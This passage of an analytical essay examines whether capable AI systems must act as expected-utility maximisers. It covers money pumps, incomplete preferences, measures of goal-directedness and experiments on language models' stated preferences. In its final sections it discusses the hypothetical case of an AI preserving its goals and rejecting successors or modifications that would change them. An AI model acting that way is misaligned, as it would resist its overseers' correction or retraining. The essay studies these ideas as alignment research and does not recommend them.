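| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any link to losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result, with the agent's probabilities derived from its preferences | Any link to losses |
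| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any link to preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | If no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some, then the policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | Agents whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive |

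Omohundro gave his own derivation in 2007, but Thornley finds that it overlooks completeness and continuity, and that it treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. One of Gustafsson's examples shows the difference. A man cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in his coffee and two, or between two and three, so he is indifferent between the options in each pair. But he can tell one from three, and prefers three. His preferences violate transitivity without containing a cycle, so the three-dollar pump does not work on him.

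A commenter under Thornley's post objected that every theorem has conditions, and that nobody should expect an English summary to list them all. The commenter also proved a small theorem, that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in what it will pay for. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. By the end, they agreed on nearly all the mathematics and both thought that completeness needed a separate defence. They disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

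In his book, Gustafsson tries to provide the missing pumps. He has one each for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. This person would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk, which may be strange but isn't a sure loss.

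The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid this behaviour. An AI that measured the badness of suffering by the number of people who suffer might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price for any reduction in the risk, however small. Bales thinks a forecaster could still reasonably assume continuity for simplicity, or use a formal model that does without it.

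Completeness matters more, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for the stronger forms of independence assume it. Without it, he can still show that an agent that avoids sure losses will have no cyclic preferences and no outright reversals like the one in the $3,000 example. These two results constrain a capable machine, but they are not enough to give it a utility function.

### An egg and a wedding album

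An agent that has to choose between two things will choose one, but this doesn't make its preferences complete. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference, which we can tell apart by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills will prefer the first once we add an eleventh bill to it. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second condition a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, which Eckersley proposed building into some machines.

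Suppose an agent has the egg. It prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but it cannot rank the album against either. A trader offers the album for the egg, and the agent may accept, since it does not prefer the egg to the album. The trader then offers the egg minus a dollar for the album, and again the agent may accept. It now has the egg it started with and one dollar less.

The agent's preferences don't force it to accept either trade, and Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss. Under this policy, the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg when it took the album, and it likes the egg minus a dollar less than the egg, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album.

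Thornley also proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the policy did cause such a conflict. The agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy rules out Y because Y is worse than A, but the agent prefers Y to X. By transitivity, X is also worse than A. Both options are therefore worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A.

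This guarantee fails if the agent cannot foresee later offers. It might swap the egg for the album and then unexpectedly have to trade the album for either the egg minus one dollar or the egg minus two dollars, both of which the policy forbids. Thornley answers that such a loss reveals only the agent's ignorance and gives us no reason to blame its preferences. That seems right as a defence of incomplete preferences, but real machines will often lack information about the next offer.

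### Should a past refusal count?

Gustafsson agrees that the simple egg-and-album pump fails, but he has a more elaborate one. The agent again holds A, and knows that the trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. It can pay one dollar and keep A.
2. It can pay two dollars and keep A.
3. It can swap A for B.
4. It can swap A for B minus a dollar.

Suppose the agent is cautious, and avoids any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and could not turn out better. It cannot rank A against B minus a dollar, so it might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with B minus a dollar and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B, so it would accept B. The second offer then amounts to a choice between A minus two dollars and B, which it cannot rank, so it might pay the two dollars. Refusing the first offer therefore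 risks ending with A minus two dollars and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A minus one dollar. So the agent pays the dollar, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all four offers.

Thornley's policy blocks the last step in this chain. An agent that has turned down B will not accept B minus a dollar, so it keeps A at the fourth offer. Likewise, an agent that has refused to pay one dollar will not pay two. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer.

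Gustafsson would reject this solution. He assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options that remain open, so at the fourth offer it should not matter that B was available a moment ago. If the agent does not prefer A to B minus a dollar, he sees nothing irrational in the agent taking B minus a dollar.

This is a good question to put to a philosopher who claims that rationality permits preferential gaps, but it is less of a problem for a forecast about machines. An engineer can make a machine record the options it has refused and follow a rule based on that record. The machine will then avoid the loss whether or not the rule has a deeper justification. Bales is also interested in forecasting, but he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purposes. He does not argue the point in detail, so his suspicion is weak evidence against Thornley's proof.

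### Subagents with vetoes

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier offered a more concrete model of incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?*. An agent might prefer anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but it can be modelled as a committee of subagents, each with an ordinary utility function, that accepts a trade only if no member objects.

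Suppose one member assigns a utility of 3 to the egg, 2 to the egg minus a dollar and 1 to the album. The other assigns 3 to the album, 2 to the egg and 1 to the egg minus a dollar. The first member vetoes swapping the egg for the album, and the second vetoes swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar. The pump therefore cannot take anything from this agent, even if the agent does not remember its past refusals.

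The vetoes also block trades that would have helped. Suppose the agent starts with the egg minus a dollar, and the trader offers first the album and then the egg. Both swaps together would give the agent the egg, which both members prefer to the egg minus a dollar. But the first member vetoes the first swap, so the agent remains a dollar worse off.

Four years after the original post, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences are a disadvantage, and Wentworth withdrew his earlier claim that there was nothing wrong with them. They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a contract among its subagents, or modify itself, so that its preferences become more complete, and that it will then do better even by its original preferences.

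A delivery robot can illustrate how such a contract would work. One of its subagents counts parcels and the other counts units of battery charge. Every morning the depot makes one of two offers, with equal probability. The first is three more parcels for one unit of charge, and the second is three more units of charge for one parcel. Each offer makes one subagent worse off, so the robot refuses both. The subagents can compare four plans before they know which offer will come:

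| Plan | Average change in parcels | Average change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both | +1 | +1 |
| Accept only the first | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Both subagents gain if they agree in advance to accept both offers. The agreement must be binding, because each morning one of them would prefer to break it. A robot that keeps the agreement acts as if a unit of charge were worth between a third of a parcel and three parcels. Agreements about other offers would narrow this range until the robot behaved as if it had a single utility function.

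Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. Under this rule, which he calls a myopic veto rule, the agent refuses any trade that one of its utility functions ranks below what it already has, without looking ahead. A robot that compared whole plans would reject "refuse both", which is worse than "accept both" in every respect. It could then pick any of the other three plans without deciding what a unit of charge is worth.

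I think the example partly supports both sides. Thornley is right that the robot can avoid the loss and keep its incomplete preferences. But if it accepts only the first offer for one week and only the second for the next, it gains an average of half a parcel and half a unit of charge a day, when it could have gained a whole one of each by accepting both offers throughout. To avoid this loss, it has to choose a plan for the whole fortnight, and every plan that avoids such losses is the best plan at *some* fixed exchange rate between parcels and charge. So within a problem that it foresees completely, a robot with incomplete preferences may be hard to distinguish from a maximiser. It does not have to use the same rate in a new problem that it did not foresee.

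Gustafsson makes the related argument that if an agent has to revise its preferences to escape a money pump, then the pump has shown that something was wrong with the original preferences. This helps Wentworth and Lorell only if the agent has no less drastic way to escape, and Thornley says it has one.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Its theorem assumes a small world where the current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state, and an agent that cares only about the state at one final time. The theorem can clear up confusions about what "coherence" means, but it covers much less than the general claim that Thornley attacked. For example, it does not apply to a robot that also cares about how it reaches the final state.

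### What immunity costs

Even if there were a money pump for every axiom, a machine might do better to leave some of its weaknesses unfixed, because it may never meet a trader who would exploit them. Gustafsson can ignore this possibility because he is asking what rationality requires. But it matters a great deal for premise 2, which is a prediction about what capable machines will do.

Bales grants that there will be pressure to remove this weakness from AI systems. People will work hard to make the systems competent, more competent ones will attract more money, and AI will help to improve its successors. But he points out that similar pressure has not removed the weakness from companies. Suppose a company's board has three members and decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent,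 but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. (Omohundro had remarked in his talk that conflicts between locally rational parts often make the whole irrational.) Companies in fierce competition still let their boards vote, presumably because such cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

Directors might notice if they were about to buy the same building for the third time, but that would support Bales's argument. If a crude safeguard can prevent the expensive mistakes, there is little reason to aim for perfect consistency.

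Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, which gives it more opportunities to be inconsistent. Bales does not regard this as decisive, and it isn't, since nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for machines.

The benefits of full immunity to money pumps are smaller than they seem. To run a money pump, a trader has to know the machine's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to offer. A trader with bad intentions usually has easier methods, such as giving the machine false information or taking advantage of its weaker understanding of the market. A machine with a perfect utility function is just as exposed to these methods as any other machine.

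Making a machine immune requires removing its inconsistencies, and that effort could instead go into something else, such as teaching the machine to understand financial markets. It also requires computation, as the preceding section described, although Bales accepts that a machine could approximate a maximiser with a reasonable amount.

The most surprising drawback he describes arises when an AI with inconsistent preferences designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI considers a change for the worse. An inconsistent AI may therefore have a reason not to build a consistent one. The example assumes that the first AI cares about outcomes regardless of who brings them about, and the AI would need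 to weigh this drawback against the losses from its own cyclic preferences. Still, the example shows that consistency is not always an improvement by an inconsistent agent's own standards.

Bales concludes that premise 2 is false as it stands, and replaces it with the weaker claim that the pressure for competence will push AI systems towards behaving like maximisers, especially in common situations, and most of all where somebody is likely to exploit them. An AI that trades with people every day would lose the inconsistencies that people can find and exploit, but might keep many others indefinitely. I find this much more plausible than the original conclusion. It still gives some support to the argument from usefulness, because designers have a reason to remove harmful inconsistencies even if they do not remove them all. But Bales adds that even if we could prove that an AI behaves as a maximiser,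 we could not predict what it will do without knowing something about its utility function, because any behaviour at all fits some utility function.

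## How can we tell whether a system maximises a utility function, and do trained models do so?

Bales's final caveat, that any behaviour fits some utility function, has a simple proof. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah built a much-discussed argument on it. A history is everything that happens up to a given moment, including the system's own actions. After observing a system, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to the history it produced and 0 to every other. No other behaviour could have scored higher, so the system has maximised this function.

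The trick also works if we know how the system would respond to every possible history. The function then awards one unit each time the system does what it would do anyway:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the delivery robot develops a fault and drives round the depot's car park until its battery is flat. Its behaviour still gets the highest possible score under this function. The agent that paid three dollars to get back to A also maximised its utility, if it valued that exact series of trades.

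Shah used the construction to argue that even if a very capable AI would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, it doesn't follow that it would be dangerous. A robot that twitches on the floor forever is also a maximiser by this standard, and it is harmless. Shah thought the danger came from goal-directed behaviour, in the everyday sense of steering towards some result in many different circumstances. He allowed that AI systems might well turn out to be goal-directed, for instance because people want to build them that way, but he argued that the theorems alone give us no reason to expect it.

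### What makes the claim testable

We can test the claim that a system maximises a utility function only if we restrict which functions count. If the robot's utility may depend only on how many parcels reach their addresses by evening, an afternoon of circling scores zero, and we can reject the claim that the robot is maximising. Wentworth's small theorem from 2024 relies on a similar restriction, that utility depends only on the final state. Its proof also fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in, as a robot with a muddy camera would be.

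A utility function over final states is too narrow to describe some sensible agents. A tourist on a scenic railway, for example, cares about the route as well as the destination. The assumption that a machine cares only about final states therefore needs an argument, and training can supply part of it. If engineers reward a system only for results, they will train out pointless circling, whether or not some strange utility function would rank it highly. We can then predict that the system won't circle from how it was trained, and the theorem adds little to that prediction.

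We can also restrict the size of the function. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. An arbitrary set of preferences needs a separate entry for each pair, while a utility function has to reproduce all the preferences from 500 numbers. If we fit those numbers to some of a system's choices and they correctly predict the rest, we have learned something about the system. Shah's function can't pass this test because it is as long as the complete list of what the system does.

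### Does coherence still push towards goals?

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepts Shah's construction but denies that it makes the older arguments irrelevant. Her first objection is that Shah's argument is about which behaviours are logically possible, while forecasting requires only probabilities. Coherence, meaning consistency among an agent's preferences and beliefs, might make some behaviours far more likely than others even if it rules none out.

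Her second objection is that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that makes its behaviour look coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it simply prefers that the user have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently in each comparison, then it is giving away a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a customer comparing it with a rival has a reason to choose the rival.

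Grace then considers where such repairs would lead, using the example of a creature that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, depending on the occasion. She expects it to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve, and thinks it very unlikely to end up wanting an intricate sequence of red and blue. A fixed rate wastes less, so the creature has more effect on how many balls it ends up with. On this view, repairs usually make a system more goal-directed in Shah's sense and rarely produce the twitching robot.

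Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the force towards coherence is, and that it has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that it may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences inside it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* includes a similar condition, that the system is already somewhat goal-directed. The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised this weakness in a comment on Grace's essay. He argued that if maximising is defined by behaviour, it covers every agent, and that a better argument from probability doesn't fix this.

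Grace's reply is convincing for the gym program, which already has goals but pursues them inconsistently. It adds to the argument from usefulness an account of how a rough goal-pursuer could become more consistent. To apply the reply to a real machine, though, we would have to find out whether the machine has such goals and how much of its behaviour they explain.

### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure of how strongly a system is directed towards a given goal. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Their measure is how much better we can predict the system by supposing that it pursues the goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

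Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves one way. To score the mouse, we first imagine a whole family of cheese-seekers, from perfect ones to hopeless ones. Each is as random as it can be while still getting the cheese as often as it does, so that we assume nothing about it beyond its level of success. We then find the member of the family that best predicts our mouse, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss:

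score = average of ln(probability that the best cheese-seeker gives to the mouse's move) − ln(1/2)

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor is a cheese-seeker that also does so 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, where ln is the natural logarithm. The coin's average is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19.

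| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the score depends on how unlikely the result is to be an accident, not on its direction. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged. A system that cannot affect the thing it supposedly wants always scores zero. The score adds up over decisions, so a long task can provide much more evidence of a goal than a short one. Ten two-way choices, each with a single right answer, allow a maximum score of 6.9.

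If we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. Shah's construction could then apply again, so MacDermott and colleagues require the investigator to name the variables that the utility may depend on, such as the position of the cheese. If those variables include the system's own actions and the class of functions is flexible enough, every system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score. They therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. We would have to score it on an effect of that text.

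They tried the measure on a small simulated grid, where an agent tries to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then kept the agent optimal but made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, as if its goal were to reach only those.

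That second result shows how the method can identify the wrong goal. The narrow goal predicts the agent's behaviour better than the true goal does, as long as the grid stays the same. If someone walled off the nearest squares, an agent with the narrow goal would be stuck, while an agent with the true goal would go to the others. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only in the circumstances where they measured it, and that two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the grid. Computing the score also requires being able to run many different agents in the same environment, and may take far too much computation outside small problems.

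The measure also cannot distinguish the robot that loads ten parcels by calculation from the one that loads ten by rule, as long as conditions at the depot stay the same.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether trained models have utility functions, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these descriptions in pairs to 23 chat models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, telling it to answer only "A" or "B". Eighteen of the models were openly available and five were proprietary. They ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so all of them are now at least a generation old.

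They put most questions ten times, and also with the options in reverse order, because models do not always repeat themselves. A model's preference for one outcome over another is thus a percentage. To turn the percentages into utilities, they suppose that each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which represents how much the model wavers about it. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

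P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If *x* has an average of 2, *y* has an average of 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's answers and used them to predict others. This is the sort of test that Shah's function would fail.

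The fit and other signs of consistency improved steadily with the models' general ability, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Larger models were more decisive and more often gave the same answer to different versions of the same comparison. Preference cycles also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from a model that answered by tossing a coin. But 500 outcomes contain over 20 million triples, so a rate just below 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles that a trader could try to exploit.

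An expected-utility maximiser's choices must fit a ranking of outcomes, and it must also value a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues tested the second requirement with gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The more capable the model, the closer the utility it gave a gamble was to the average utility of the results. This was also true when the question left out the probabilities and the model had to judge for itself, for example, how likely each candidate was to win an election.

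This test is harder to pass than it looks. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the sizes of utilities are derived from choices among gambles, so for an agent that satisfies the axioms, a gamble's utility automatically equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Here the sizes come from how firmly a model chooses between two certain outcomes, and they need not match the sizes that choices among gambles would give.

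Another experiment tested whether models value some states as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, for example, hard work makes a promotion more likely. In larger models, the utility of a starting state was closer to the value calculated from the final states it tends to lead to. When the researchers reversed the odds, so that hard work made promotion *less* likely, the pattern disappeared. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating from the probabilities they were given. They seem to have relied instead on what they had learned about the world. The experiment is therefore mixed evidence that the models plan, because a planner should use the odds it is given.

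Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probe did nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the answers. The internal activity of these models therefore contains information about utility, but a probe cannot show that a model uses that information when choosing. Using it to choose is what distinguishes a choice machine from an as-if maximiser.

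### Whose preferences are they?

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Critics dispute that the models' answers support this conclusion, partly because the answers can depend on the order of the options. One critic found that GPT-4o-mini's choice between saving a life and receiving $30 changed when the two options were swapped. In the researchers' own data, when comparisons are close, GPT-4o often favours whichever option is labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favours B.

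The method handles this by averaging over both orders. A model that always says "A" chooses *x* every time when *x* comes first and never when it comes second, so it scores 50%, which the researchers count as indifference. They reply to critics that a person with no preference who had to pick one might also always pick the first. This is reasonable, but a score of 50% could also come from a model that had not understood the question, or from one with a preferential gap, like the person who cannot rank the egg and the album. Thornley's test, which improves one option slightly and checks whether the answer becomes firm, would help here. Larger models are more decisive, so they have fewer such pairs, but this does not show which explanation applies to the pairs that remain.

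The wording of the question may matter more. Asking a model which state of the world it would prefer is like asking which piece of news it would rather hear. A person might answer that quite differently from a question about what they would do if their choice decided the matter. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, spelling, phrasing and labels, mainly with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the utilities stayed much the same. But in all these variations the model still had to choose, with no room to reason and no stake in the answer.

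In the same work, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as particular politicians, so that they could compare the models' politics with those of public figures. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One sentence of instruction can therefore give the same network very different preferences. This suggests that the utilities measured without such an instruction belong to the character that the developers trained the model to play by default, and perhaps not to anything deeper. If so, utility functions may fit larger models better partly because those models have a better grasp of what a consistent character would say. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggest that overlapping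 training text is the cause.

This may not matter much for the argument from usefulness, since a system that consistently acts as some character will pursue that character's goals. It matters more for the argument from persistence, because an optimiser that another sentence can replace does not look like a stable starting point.

### Preferences over time

One of the experiments fits poorly with the idea of growing coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, to measure how steeply each model discounts the future. They left out of the main analysis any model whose answers gave no consistent curve. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and the fit improved as models became more capable. They take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future.

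Hyperbolic discounting is also a standard example of inconsistency over time. Suppose an agent values a sum that arrives in *n* months at the sum divided by (1 + 0.1*n*). Offered $1,000 in twelve months or $1,050 in thirteen, it values them at $454.5 and $456.5 and chooses to wait for the $1,050. A year later, the $1,050 is still a month away and worth only $954.5 to the agent, so it takes the $1,000 instead. It reverses its plan without learning anything new. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage each month never does this.

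The experiment did not test for such a reversal, because every question included $1,000 *now* as an option. But if a model applied its discount curve again each month, someone could charge it for switching its choice. A model can therefore look more like a maximiser in a single session and still fail to act like one over a year.

### Later tests

Other researchers have tested models with more structured choices, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend and found that its purchases mostly met economists' conditions for a consistent buyer. Hagendorff and colleagues found in the same year that later generations of models departed less from rational choice, which agrees with the trend in *Utility Engineering*. Models have done worse at revising their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2026 that language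 models failed to apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, but improved greatly with training. An expected-utility maximiser needs sound probabilities as well as consistent preferences, so a model could pass every test of its preferences and still make choices that satisfy them poorly.

It is relevant that training helped. *Revealed Rationality* argues that violations of rationality can have real consequences and that people can reduce them. Bales expected competition to create pressure to reduce such violations, and that pressure could evidently have an effect.

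Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate beliefs from preferences. They ask a model how likely the relevant facts are and what it would decide, then calculate which weighting of the possible mistakes best explains its decisions. A model that recommends treatment when it puts the chance of an illness at 20%, but not at 10%, is acting as if a missed illness were between four and nine times as bad as a needless treatment. If it then recommends treatment at 5% for a similar patient, which would require a ratio above nineteen, no single weighting explains all three decisions. This method tests the model on decisions of a kind people actually ask it to make, without relying on its own description of its values.

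In their most notorious result, Mazeika and colleagues used fitted utilities to infer "exchange rates" between lives. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model might deny any such preference if asked directly. The experiment has since been repeated on newer models. A comment on the later tests, *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, accepts that models probably have reasonably consistent ethical preferences, but argues that the size of these preferences, and probably even their direction, changes with the framing, at least when the model has no chance to reason first. The commenter calls "utility maximizer" a large overstatement. This seems right, because a model has no single exchange rate to maximise by if the direction of its preference depends on how the question is worded.

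### From answers to actions

*Utility Engineering* acknowledges that it deals almost entirely with stated preferences. In the part that comes closest to testing action, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above what guessing among many paintings would achieve, but in a large share of choices the models passed over what they supposedly valued most, even though they only had to name a painting. The researchers also inserted their questions into long records of software engineering work and found that the utilities hardly changed. This shows that a long text does not disturb the answers, but not that the utilities guide the work.

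*Do LLMs have desires* describes a more direct test, which is to find out what a model prefers, make that outcome depend on the quality of its work, and see whether it tries harder. The difficulty is finding tasks on which it can try harder. Telling models to give their absolute best effort did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, apparently because they already do their best on these by default. It did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, as judged by a panel of language models. Models therefore seem to put full effort into mathematics problems even when nothing they prefer depends on the result, and their training on such problems explains this more easily than a ranking of outcomes does.

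For long tasks, we can look for evidence of a goal in how a system fails. Suppose the delivery robot repeats the same round a hundred times and fails on thirty. If it leaves the parcels at the same wrong warehouse all thirty times, we could predict its failures by assuming that its goal is to deliver them there. No simple goal will predict the failures if each one ends in a different place. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) similarly divides AI models' errors into a part that is the same in repeated runs and a part that varies. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of error that varied, and in several settings larger models were less consistent in their failures than smaller ones.

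This is evidence against a smooth progression from bigger models to maximisers, though the varying share of errors can mislead, because it can rise even when a model makes fewer errors of both kinds. If a new model cuts its consistent errors from 20 to 5 per hundred runs and its varying errors from 10 to 5, the varying share rises from a third to a half.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model applies to a goal it is given. They estimate each model's ability from separate subtasks and compare this with its performance on the whole task. Most of the models did worse than their abilities allowed, and encouragement in the instructions made only a moderate difference. So a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently, and have the skills to bring some of them about, without reliably using those skills.

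## Why would an optimiser build successors with the same goal?

The argument from persistence assumes a machine that pursues goals reliably, which today's language models may not do. Such a machine rates building a successor as it rates any other action, using its current utility function.

### A hundred clips or a thousand stamps

A stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it can build one of two successors. One, the clip-maker, would have the same goal and make 100 paperclips. The other, the stamp collector, would have a new goal and would collect 1,000 stamps and make five paperclips.

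| Successor | Score by the AI's present goal | Score by the successor's own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-maker | 100 | 100 |
| Stamp collector | 5 | 1,000 |

The AI builds the clip-maker because 100 is more than five. When the results are uncertain, it averages over them as usual, still using its present utility function.

An agent that instead scored each successor by the successor's own utility function would build the stamp collector. This would be an odd way to choose, because utilities have no natural unit. A successor that made the same 100 clips but counted each as ten would also score 1,000.

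*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI considering whether to switch its goal from making paperclips to making thumbtacks. Because the AI has not switched yet, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will probably keep its old one. A new goal can also work directly against the old one. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

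Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill people for the same reason. If he took it, he would approve of the killings afterwards. But he has to decide beforehand, while he still thinks killing is terrible. He also has to know what the pill does, and an AI would face that difficulty many times over. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that it might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophic one. (Whether any real machine could manage this is a separate question.)

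In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity and restricts it to final goals, those an agent pursues for their own sake. The paperclip AI will drop its subgoal of buying steel wire if it finds a cheaper material. The tendency also requires that the final goal cover what happens after the AI is replaced. If the AI cared only about clips made before midnight, and no successor could start work until morning, all successors would score the same on its goal.

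Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goal may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another pursues the same goal. An AI that maximises paperclips therefore has no reason to resist being replaced by one that would make more of them.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so helps achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Forecasts about AIs with unknown goals usually assume only means-rationality. They argue that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning a goal, because once the agent has abandoned it, it isn't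 failing to take the means to any goal it still has.

This may be correct about what counts as irrational, but it does not affect the paperclip example. That AI builds the clip-maker because its decision procedure compares 100 with five, and it would do so even if no principle of rationality required it. The objection is stronger against people who infer from intelligence alone that an AI will preserve its goals. If a system has goals but does not choose by scoring predicted results, we can't assume that it will keep those goals just because it is clever.

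### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. At each step in the paper's model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent can make any such change at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real machine could do.

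Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the utility of a step *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step from now on adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
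- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will continue to choose its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but takes into account that a changed policy will choose different actions.

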